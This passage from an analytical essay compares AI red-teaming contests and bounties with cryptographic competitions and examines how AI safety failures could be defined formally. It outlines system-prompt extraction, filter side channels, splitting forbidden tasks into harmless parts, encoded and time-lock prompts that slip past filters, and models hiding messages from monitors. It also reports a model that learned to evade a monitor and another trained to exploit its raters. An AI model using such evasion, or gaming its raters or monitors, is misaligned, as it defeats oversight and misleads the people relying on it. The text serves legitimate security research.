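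Anyone could enter attack programs, which altered pictures to fool classifiers, or defence programs, which were classifiers meant to resist such attacks. Entrants could test and improve their programs in three practice rounds. In the October 2017 final, the organisers ran 156 attacks against 107 defences on 5,000 pictures they had kept secret.

An attack succeeded if it made the classifier mislabel a picture while changing each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, so that a person would still see the same object. Defences scored only for correct labels, so they gained nothing by refusing to answer. But attackers had little information, because their programs had to alter the pictures without querying the classifiers they would face.

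Each defence's score was the share of attacked pictures it labelled correctly, averaged over all the attacks. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that caused it to make the most errors.

| Defence | Rank | Correct, average over all attacks | Correct, against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
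| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TsAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won with a network designed to remove the attackers' changes from a picture before classifying it. The defence scored very well on average but very poorly in the last column. The last column is the better guide to security because real attackers would use whatever works best, and by that measure the defence that came 24th would have won. Cryptographers likewise judge a cipher by the best known attack on it, without averaging in the attacks that failed.

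The baseline probably did so badly because attackers knew it well. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), its developers published the classifier after the first round, which let entrants design attacks with full knowledge of it. TsAIL, which also won both attack tracks, developed its main attack on eight classifiers, including the baseline. Most entrants' defences stayed private until the contest was over, so their scores partly reflect attackers' lack of knowledge about them.

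Attacks also kept improving. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports a new attack on the three highest-ranked defences and three of the organisers' baselines. It succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the contest a few months earlier.

### Guarding a six-character secret

Researchers from ETH Zurich and other institutions ran a language model contest at the 2024 SaTML conference. They put a random string of six letters and digits into a model's instructions, and entrants had to stop the model from revealing it. Entrants could use extra instructions, a small program that edited the model's answers and a prompt telling a language model to edit them, each no longer than 512 characters (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

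To win, an attacker had to submit the correct secret string, a condition as exact as recovering a cipher's key. Each attacker had ten guesses per defence. The string had six characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, so there were 62^6, or about 57 billion, possible strings and almost no chance of winning by luck.

A defence could protect the secret by making the model refuse every request, so the organisers tested each defended model on ordinary exam-style questions, read the defences and held test conversations. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences that teams submitted.

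Attackers could not see how a defence worked, but they could experiment without limit on copies that held other secrets. In the scored stage, the secret stayed fixed. A team earned 1,000 points if it needed only one conversation, and 50 fewer for each additional one.

Whenever a team broke a defence, the defence's value fell by 15% for every team that had broken it or would do so later. After ten breaks it was worth a fifth of its original value. Teams therefore had a reason to work on the defences that others found hard. eSTREAM's committee had also wanted to steer cryptanalysts away from easy targets, but it didn't reward them for following its focus label.

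The attackers broke all 44 defences. According to the organisers' announcement, *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024), the winning attack team, WreckTheLine, broke more than 30 on the first day and every defence except its own within a week. Attackers broke the best two defences, both by a team called Hestia, only three times in total. Hestia also came third as an attacker and WreckTheLine third as a defender, so, as in eSTREAM, some of the best designers were among the best attackers.

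Every defence failed, although only 4% of the 137,063 conversations revealed a secret. A company that looked at this percentage alone might think the defences had done well.

All three winning teams put false secrets in the model's instructions as decoys. These slowed attackers down, but attackers learned to recognise them. Some filters even helped attackers by reacting differently when an answer contained the true secret. Attackers could use this difference, which cryptographers would call a side channel, to check a possible secret without using one of their ten guesses.

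A more capable model was not safer. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although Hestia's members found that GPT-3.5 followed their instructions better. Once an attacker got GPT-3.5 to comply, it was also better at disguising the secret to get it past the filters.

Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the defenders had an unusually easy task because they knew exactly which short string to protect. A filter against harmful advice can't work by checking for one known string.

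### Amazon's repeated tournaments

Defenders in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025 could repair a defence after seeing how it failed, which SaTML's defenders could not do. Amazon chose ten university teams and gave each $250,000. Five built AI coding assistants and five built programs to attack them. In *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe three tournaments of 5,000 conversations each, and a final.

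An attacking program won a conversation if the assistant wrote insecure Python code or helped with a cyberattack. Code counted as insecure if Amazon's code analysis software flagged it. Three security experts decided the remaining cases by majority vote. Checking whether every piece of code was malicious would have taken too long, so they judged the attacker's request instead. If its purpose was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attack counted as a success, even if the code was harmless. This rule was easier to apply, but it no longer measured quite what Amazon wanted to prevent.

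To protect usefulness, Amazon compared each assistant with the original model on harmless tasks and multiplied its defence score by the fourth power of the result. In the first tournament one team resisted 87.1% of attacks but kept only 74.7% of the original model's usefulness. Its score was

87.1 × 0.747^4 ≈ 27,

which put it fourth out of five, although only one team had resisted more attacks. The penalty seems to have worked, since by the third tournament every assistant kept at least 95% of its usefulness. Amazon had to keep adding new tests to stop teams from preparing for the old ones, and some of these disguised harmless tasks to look like attacks.

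The attackers knew much less than eSTREAM's cryptanalysts. Amazon built a new model for the contest so that nobody could study a public copy, and it shuffled the teams' identities before each tournament. After attackers complained that they learned too little from 200 conversations with each assistant, Amazon added 200 unscored ones. Attacking programs could adapt automatically based on these, but their designers could not change the programs by hand before the scored round.

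Adding up the results for the five assistants gives the following totals.

| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with insecure code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Conversations with help for a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Both, as a share of 5,000 conversations | 31% | 32% | 24% |

Sahai and colleagues conclude that the assistants became safer with each tournament. This is clearly true of help with cyberattacks, but the figures for insecure code are harder to interpret because the attackers were also improving and had begun to focus on insecure code.

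Rankings changed a lot from one tournament to the next. Sahai and colleagues think this happened because defenders trained their assistants on the attacks that had just beaten them, so the most successful attackers lost their advantage. A team could therefore gain by saving its best attack for the final. eSTREAM's cryptanalysts had less reason to wait, since someone else might publish the same attack first.

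Four teams from each side reached the final, where eight experts also attacked the assistants by hand and then chose the winners by discussion. The University of Illinois won as defender and Purdue University as attacker, and each team received another $250,000, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*. The teams published papers on their methods, but the tournament results tables leave out the teams' names, so readers cannot tell from them which design did best.

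Sahai and colleagues recommended more frequent tournaments and suggested that attackers help test usefulness. Amazon adopted both ideas in 2026. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournaments between March and August, before a final in September. Under Amazon's new rules, the attacking teams also build simulated ordinary users, who ask the assistants to extend web applications. The attackers then try to find and exploit weaknesses in the finished applications. A working exploit is a better winning condition than a warning from code analysis software, because it proves that the weakness is real.

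### Contests in which outsiders only attack

AI Singapore, a national research programme, ran a contest with separate attack and defence tracks. In the attack track, from July to September 2024, entrants tried to jailbreak models the organisers chose. Of 111 teams, 32 beat the organisers' baseline, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *2024 Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs (Track 1) Prize Giving* (2024).

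*Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the track's two stages. Teams first wrote one prompt for each of 50 harmful requests, and the organisers tried these on two models the teams knew and one they did not. The ten best teams then submitted programs that had to write prompts for 35 unseen requests. The second stage exposed attacks that depended on familiar requests. On Llama 2, the team hacktech succeeded with 62% of the first set of requests, but its program succeeded with only 6% of the second. The success rate of the winner, DeepAttack, fell only from 96% to 91%.

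The organisers combined each team's success rates on the three models with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest rate, so an attack had to work on every model to score well. For example, rates of 80%, 50% and 20% have an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 36%.

An undisclosed language model decided which answers counted as harmful, and five people then reviewed the five best teams' results. The reviewers were given written rules, such as ignoring vague answers but accepting ones with errors, but they still disagreed widely. Four of them gave DeepAttack a success rate between 91% and 95%, the highest of the five teams, while the other gave it 52%, the lowest. The human review also reversed the order of the teams in second and third place.

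AI Singapore's *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs* opened its defence track in January 2025, more than three months after its attack track had closed, so entrants in the attack track could not adapt their attacks to the new defences. Defences had to work on three different models and change only the prompt. That excluded safety training, but meant anyone could add a successful defence to an existing model.

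The security company Gray Swan runs public contests for attacking AI agents. In spring 2025 it held one with the UK AI Security Institute, offering $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to elicit 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, such as revealing confidential data, from 22 anonymous models, and new behaviours were added in four weekly waves. They succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025).

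In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants learned immediately from AI judges whether an attack had worked, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals. The contest also set aside $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the models refused, which is a good way to protect the models' usefulness. But the rules banned automated attacks, and participants who tried to identify a model risked disqualification, so the results cover only what people could do by hand against systems they knew little about.

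Microsoft told attackers more about the defences in LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants sent emails containing prompt injections to a simulated AI email assistant. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent a message that its user had not asked for, which a program could check. MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) stresses that participants could develop their attacks against specific defences, so the contest tested those defences against adaptive attacks.

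Contests can also show how many attackers a defence stops. In September 2025 two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a contest with 11 tasks, most of which involved getting protected information out of an AI system. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) report in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* that about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the easiest task but only 34% solved the last, which combined several defences. They take this as evidence that layered defences frustrate even skilled attackers. The results do suggest that layered defences take more effort to beat, but 74 participants still solved the last task, some without using a feature that the designers had expected to be part of the attack.

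AI companies also pay bounties for attacks on their own safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get one of its models to answer all ten forbidden questions despite new input and output filters. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it and nobody succeeded. But the filters also blocked too many harmless questions, so Anthropic made them less strict and invited the public to attack the new version for a week in February 2025. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first test had provided little evidence about the second version, which needed its own testing, just as a cipher needs new analysis after a change.

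Contests limited to manual attacks, such as Gray Swan's in 2025, are no longer a realistic test of AI defences, because AI agents can now find successful attacks on even the most resistant models.

### Planted trojans and hidden goals

SaTML's six-character string is a planted secret, which organisers hide so that anyone can check whether an attacker has found it. Organisers can also plant hidden behaviour in a model to test methods of detecting it.

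The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, ran an open contest on trojans in 2023. It trained language models to produce certain harmful texts in response to secret triggers, then gave entrants the models and the texts and asked them to work out the triggers. The best teams scored about 0.16 out of 1 for how closely their answers matched the planted triggers, roughly what they could have scored by submitting random sentences of a similar kind. But they found many other inputs that produced the same harmful texts.

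Those other inputs make it harder to define a win. In the attack on F-FCSR-H, an equivalent internal state worked as well as the real one. But an unplanned trigger shows only that someone can make the model misbehave, and doesn't reveal what the person who planted the trojan knows. Organisers have to decide in advance whether entrants must recover that knowledge or only make the model misbehave. A separate trojan contest at SaTML in 2024 scored entrants on how harmful a model's answers became when their string was added to a request, so the string did not have to match the planted one.

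In a blind audit published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal. They trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that rated its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because the raters were said to like it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and did not find it. This is weak evidence because only one team had such limited access, but it fits the cryptographers' view that testers should know as much as possible about a system.

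Unlike eSTREAM, blind audits test the investigators' methods, because the organisers already know that the model has a hidden goal. How far the results apply to goals that nobody planted is a separate question.

### Comparison with eSTREAM

The table compares these contests with eSTREAM. The column on designs refers to the defences, not the attacks.

| Contest | Open call | Several phases | Published designs | Repairs allowed | Lasting recommendation | Revision after a break |
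|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSTREAM | Yes | Three | Before the attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIPS 2017 | Yes | Three practice rounds and a final | One baseline during the contest, leading entries afterwards | Between rounds | No | No |
| SaTML 2024 | Yes | Defence, then attack | Afterwards | No | No | No |
| AI Singapore | Yes | Attack track, then defence track | Some of the attacked models named | Not in the attack track | No | No |
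| Amazon Nova 2025 | Ten chosen teams | Three tournaments and a final | Afterwards | Between tournaments | No | No |
| Attack-only contests and bounties | Attackers only | Some | Varies | By the developer, if at all | No | No |
| Trojan contests and blind audit | Investigators only | Some | Models supplied to most investigators | No | No | No |

None of these contests published the entrants' defences before the attacks began. Attackers at SaTML came closest to knowing the defences because they could experiment as much as they liked, but they still had to guess how each one worked. Amazon allowed repairs but kept the designs private, whereas eSTREAM's cryptanalysts could read both a cipher and its repaired version.

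None of the contests produced a list of recommended defences either. SaTML's organisers had little basis for one, since attackers had broken every entry. The others ranked their entrants and paid the prizes. A ranking is a poor substitute for a list of recommendations because it always has a winner, even if all the entries are weak. eSTREAM's committee, by contrast, could have selected nothing in a category, as NESSIE did with stream ciphers.

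The NIPS contest also had no list to revise. The new attack of 2018 did better against its leading defences, but TsAIL is still the winner. eSTREAM, by contrast, still had a committee, which removed F-FCSR-H from its portfolio.

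## Can an AI safety failure be defined as exactly as a broken cipher?

Some AI safety failures can be defined as exactly as a broken cipher. If a model has to keep a password secret and an attacker obtains it, nobody can dispute that the defence failed. But most harms that worry AI companies are much harder to define, so competition organisers would have to decide who had won without an exact rule.

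*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) explains that cryptographers usually define security through games, such as the distinguishing game for stream ciphers. The table compares five parts of such a definition with their nearest equivalents for a filter meant to stop a chatbot from helping people build weapons.

| Part of the definition | Stream cipher | Weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm | The published specification | One version of the filter and of the chatbot behind it |
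| Winning condition | The attacker tells keystream from random bits | The chatbot gives real help with a weapon |
| Ideal object | Truly random bits | Perhaps a chatbot that never learned about weapons |
| Class of attackers | Anyone within stated limits on time and data | Anyone who can send text, perhaps from many accounts |
| Correctness requirement | The receiver recovers every message exactly | Harmless questions still get useful answers |

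The fixed algorithm is the easiest part to supply. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that companies often update their models without saying so, which leaves researchers unsure what they tested. Organisers can avoid this by freezing a copy of the whole system, though the results would then apply only to that copy.

Sensible limits on the attackers are harder to set. Researchers who study image classifiers usually let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, so that a picture of a cat still shows a cat and any other label is a mistake. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such limit, since the chatbot should refuse to help with a weapon however the user phrases the request. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can also retrain it, even if this ruins its other abilities.

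The attacker's knowledge also matters. A trained chemist may need help with only one step, while a beginner could fail even with full instructions. The distinguishing game avoids this problem by giving the attacker the keystream, as if they already knew every message.

The best candidate for the ideal object comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something. A model that has unlearned one data point should be indistinguishable from a model that was never trained on it. This definition is exact, and some methods satisfy it exactly, but it stops working when the aim is to remove a whole topic. Rando and colleagues note that a model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles without being trained on the books. Knowledge about weapons likewise overlaps with ordinary biology and chemistry, so nobody can say exactly which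 pages should be left out of the ideal chatbot's training data. Training such a chatbot for comparison could also cost millions of dollars.

### Deciding what counts as harm

In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini said he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Such a function would supply the missing winning condition.

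Harm is hard to define exactly, partly because it depends on context. The same paragraph about a toxic gas could protect a factory worker or help a poisoner. Rando and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a user types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, so the output is harmful even though the user learns nothing from it.

Early studies of jailbreaks avoided defining failure by searching answers for stock phrases of refusal. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge each answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared such a judge with a person on 618 answers. The person counted 494 as breaches and the judge counted 402. They disagreed on 212, about a third. That overstates the usual rate of disagreement, because the judge had been undecided or inconsistent on most of the 618. But the sample also included 80 answers on which the judge had given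 the same verdict five times, and the person disagreed with 17 of those verdicts. Only one person checked the answers, so it isn't clear whether the person or the judge was right.

Small models can be far worse judges. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested small models that agreed with a leading model's verdicts on nearly four fifths of answers, yet reported jailbreak success rates more than twenty times too low. They labelled compliant answers as evasive, especially when the request was framed as fiction or as a question about the past. When a test set is mostly refusals, a judge can agree with a better one on most answers and still miss nearly every successful attack.

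Judges are also better at recognising explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Weapons pose a further problem because instructions for making them can sound dangerous but be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research in which models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that only sounded harmful. People without expert knowledge cannot reliably tell such answers from harmful ones either. A cryptographer can run an attack to check whether it works, but nobody should build a weapon to test a chatbot's instructions.

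Prizes would make these errors worse. Attackers could aim for answers that the judge scores highly, and defenders could build an output filter that resembles the judge. Such a filter would score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Written rules and a panel of experts would help, but AI Singapore's reviewers disagreed widely despite having written rules.

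### Harmless answers that add up to a harmful one

Even a perfect judge of single answers would miss some attacks. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers. Its example is ransomware, malicious software whose component functions can each have an innocent use. A filter that checks each conversation separately would find only harmless requests.

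An attacker can assemble a forbidden text from parts a chatbot supplies only if they know how to put the parts together. Every forbidden text consists of letters, for example, but a chatbot that supplies the alphabet does not reveal any of those texts.

To measure such attacks, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stopped asking whether any single answer was forbidden. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and had a small model attack a larger one protected by filters. They then measured how much more confident the small model became in the correct option. If its confidence rises from p to q, the leak is

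q × log(q / p).

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the factor q gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

| Attacking model and topic | Leak from harmless sub-questions | Leak from a jailbreak method (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
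| Llama-8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The harmless sub-questions leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could be due to chance. They also set off the filters less often.

This measure is a better starting point for a definition than judging each answer, because it compares what attackers know before and after the attack. But it requires a question with a known correct answer and an estimate of what the attacker already knew. Organisers could supply both for a test, though not for every real attacker. The 2024 paper also proves that any guaranteed limit on such leaks makes the model less useful, since honest users often need the same information.

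### The two games of Villa and colleagues

A weapons filter that refuses every request never leaks anything. Similarly, an encryption device that ignores the message and sends random bits is perfectly secret, but the receiver can't recover the message. Cryptographers exclude such devices by requiring that decryption always return the original message, which anyone can test, but no such test exists for a chatbot's usefulness.

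Villa and colleagues try to address usefulness and security together by defining two games. The completeness game has no attacker. A model learns from data, and a procedure with no access to the model chooses a question. The system is p-complete if its answer is acceptable with probability at least p, whichever efficient procedure chooses the question.

In the security game, an attacker chooses the question and wins if the system's answer is unacceptable. Depending on the version, the attacker may also inspect the model, tamper with its training data or plant text in the material it reads. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning minus the system's failure rate without an attack. If a system normally gives acceptable answers 98% of the time and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 28 percentage points. A separate rule excludes trivial wins, such as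 training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

A filter that refuses everything does badly in both games, because an acceptable answer has to be helpful as well as harmless. But both games depend on a rule, or predicate, that decides whether an answer is acceptable. Villa and colleagues state that no program can implement this rule; they assume it and work out what would follow. Organisers who used the framework for a weapons filter would still have to decide what counts as help with a weapon.

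The framework does make it possible to reason about combinations of models. Suppose one model proposes answers that are helpful with probability 0.99, and a second correctly judges whether they are harmless with probability 0.97. The chance of at least one error is at most 4%, so the combined system is acceptable with probability at least 0.96. Cryptographers use similar reasoning to build large systems from parts they have analysed separately.

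Villa and colleagues also prove that one strict definition of privacy for training data conflicts with usefulness. In this definition, the attacker chooses all but one of a model's n training examples and names two candidates for the last one. A coin toss decides which candidate is used. The attacker then inspects the trained model and guesses which candidate was used. Let ε be the largest amount by which any attacker's success rate can exceed one half.

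Now suppose that the model learns to tell cats from dogs, and that its accuracy is p. Reverse the label on one training picture, so that a cat becomes a "dog". This can change the model's chance of giving the original, correct label to a new picture by at most 2ε, because otherwise an attacker could detect the change too often. After n such steps every label is reversed. The model has then learned to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", and gives the original label with probability only 1 − p. The total change, p − (1 − p), can be at most 2nε, so

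p ≤ 1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and an ε of 0.0001, the model can be right at most 60% of the time. If ε were as small as cryptographers usually want, such as 2^-128, the model could do no better than chance. But with an ε of 0.001, the formula gives 150%, which sets no limit. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't hide every training example as well as a cipher hides a message, but it doesn't rule out weaker kinds of privacy.

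### Proofs that filtering is impossible

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filters must fail even if everyone agrees on what is harmful. They start from Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour is acceptable. A filter therefore can't recognise all malicious code. However, as they acknowledge, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. Antivirus software is useful despite the theorem, and a cautious filter could refuse any code it can't analyse.

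Their other argument applies to real computers. Suppose a user tells a model to encode its answers, and the filter sees only the encoded text. Any harmless sentence might then stand for a harmful one, so a filter that has to block every harmful text in every possible code must block everything or nothing. Even if the filter allowed only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time.

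This proof assumes that the model can apply the code without mistakes and that the filter has no access to it. A filter that also reads the user's request might detect the instruction to use a code, a case the strict proof does not cover.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that prompt filters can fail too. Its proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed number of steps unless one knows a shortcut. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares the result ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 33, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can skip most of the work by calculating that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 powers. Ten squarings give 2^1024, and 1024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2^4,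 or 16. In a real puzzle, the divisor is hundreds of digits long, and only the puzzle's maker knows its factors.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt by encoding it in choices of wording that vary at random in ordinary prompts. The key is the answer to a time-lock puzzle, which is also hidden in the prompt. The attacker made the puzzle, so they know the answer without solving it. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the key it cannot tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

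The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter has to let innocent prompts through. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this as realistic, since a developer with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's technology instead of the model. The weakest assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real losses, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

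They also prove a result about output filters, including filters with more computing time than the model. In the proof, a malicious model hides messages in normal-looking answers, which are harmful according to a measure that neither the model nor the filter can access. Villa and colleagues object that the proof constructs the model and the measure of harm together, so the two in effect share a secret channel. The result is therefore much less relevant to a weapons filter, because the organisers would fix the meaning of harm before anyone submitted a defence.

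Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no fast filter can guarantee safety for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A competition would test particular filters on particular models, and some of those filters could still work well. But organisers should not claim that a surviving filter blocks all harmful requests.

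### When the AI system is the adversary

Ball and colleagues' results are more worrying if the model cooperates with an attacker. If the two share a secret key, they can hide harmful requests even from filters that have far more computing time than the main proof allows. A model with a trojan poses much the same problem, because it responds to a secret trigger that the filter does not have.

A model with a hidden goal may cause a safety failure without an outside attacker. If a weapons filter fails, someone can examine the answer it let through. Successful deception leaves no comparable evidence, because the deceptive model behaves just as an honest one would.

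Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Experts must be able to confidently label each example as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and wants.

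It can be hard to tell whether an animal is being deceptive. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A researcher could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similar tests are possible with AI models, but each example takes careful work.

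Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model may have been hiding its reasons, or may have picked up a habit of wording without any intention to mislead.

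If organisers plant a hidden goal in a model, they know what entrants should find. But Smith and colleagues doubt that a model trained to misbehave after a trigger is being strategically deceptive, since it may be reacting by reflex. A model that researchers tell to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. So a method that wins a contest with such models might miss deception that arose without anyone planting it.

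Smith and colleagues consider some alternatives, such as testing for statements that a model believes to be false. But prompts can change what a model seems to believe, so it can be hard to tell a lie from an honest mistake. They also think that reading a model's written reasoning is a sound method for current models but may not be enough for future ones.

### Safety properties with exact definitions

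Several safety properties have exact definitions, usually because someone replaced a broad aim with a narrower one. The six-character string at SaTML is the simplest example. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses planted markers in three games that test whether an AI agent obeys the wrong instructions, reveals secrets or misuses tools. A program can check whether a marker appears, but *AgentSecBench* acknowledges that this does not catch every breach. For example, an agent could reveal the meaning of a private document without repeating the marker in it.

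Certified robustness gives an exact guarantee for image classifiers by proving that no change to a picture within a stated distance can alter its label. One method adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original picture can shift each label's share of the votes only slightly, so if the leading label is far enough ahead, no change within a certain distance can overturn the result. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the designer can choose in advance.

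This definition has a winning condition and a limit on attackers, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But an attacker can ignore the distance limit and make a larger change to a picture that still wouldn't fool a person. Rando and colleagues therefore describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security. They suggest that researchers could define similar limited problems for jailbreaks, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length.

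*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security for agents by comparison with a convincing ideal, a reference agent that has the same plan and security rules but never obeys planted instructions. An agent is secure if planted instructions cannot make it reveal anything the reference agent would not reveal. Noninterference, an older rule for secure software, is too strict for a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free, because it requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data.

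Suppose the assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who tricks it into sending the calendar gains nothing, because a meeting request would have worked too. Getting the assistant to include a password-reset code counts as a leak, because the reference agent would never send one.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool that an attacker could misuse. The proof, which a computer has checked, covers every way of choosing which text the model obeys. It assumes that each planted instruction triggers only one action and that the model's decisions about when to obey do not depend on secrets.

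Whether an agent counts as secure still depends on what the attacker is assumed to observe. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of each reply. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra, but one who can also time them learns whether a private value matches the approved text. The definition does not cover agents that choose every action as they go, or harmful actions that leak no information. An agent barred from using any tools satisfies it trivially, so usefulness needs a separate test here too.

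Privacy is a good example of a vague aim that was given an exact definition. Organisations used to remove names from a database and call it anonymous, but researchers could often identify people by matching it with other records. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a definition, called differential privacy, that doesn't depend on which details are sensitive. An analysis meets it if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, every possible result is at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A smaller ε means more privacy.

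For example, suppose researchers ask people whether they have an embarrassing habit. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the habit says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single answer reveals much, but the researchers can estimate how common the habit is. If 40% of people say "yes", about 30% have it, because 1/4 + 0.30/2 = 0.40.

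The cats-and-dogs theorem does not rule out this level of privacy. A ratio of 3 would let an attacker in that game guess correctly up to 75% of the time, an advantage of 0.25. At that advantage, the formula places no limit on accuracy for two or more training examples.

Dwork's definition, like Dongol's, works because it sets an achievable standard. Readers of any useful survey may learn something about the people in it, but the definition ensures that they learn little more than if any one person had stayed out. A definition for the weapons filter could similarly limit how much more an attacker learns with the chatbot than without it. The obstacle is that the value of a chatbot's help depends on the attacker, whereas people can calculate the probabilities in differential privacy from the method itself.

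### Competitions without a full definition

The US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) held a public selection for an encryption standard before cryptographers had a modern definition of secure encryption. It asked for algorithms in 1973 and 1974, and in 1977 it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), developed from an IBM design. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the first modern definition in 1982. According to Villa and colleagues, early designers relied on informal arguments, and people considered an algorithm secure until someone broke it.

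DES nevertheless held up well for two decades. Its greatest practical weakness was its 56-bit key, which was short enough for a purpose-built machine to find by brute force in 1998. This suggests that a competition for AI defences could start before there is a complete theory. But DES's attackers had an exact goal, since anyone could check whether they had found the key, and attackers of a weapons filter have no such goal.

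In his 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini asked whether research on defending classifiers had reached the stage of cryptography in the 1990s, and concluded instead that "We are crypto pre-Shannon". In the 1940s Claude Shannon had given an exact definition of perfect secrecy, under which an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message learns nothing about which message the sender chose. Before then, cryptographers could judge ciphers mainly by which ones had been broken. Carlini was speaking about image classifiers, where a wrong label is an exact winning condition for an attacker. Defences against harmful answers lack such a condition, so they are even further from the exactness of Shannon's definition.

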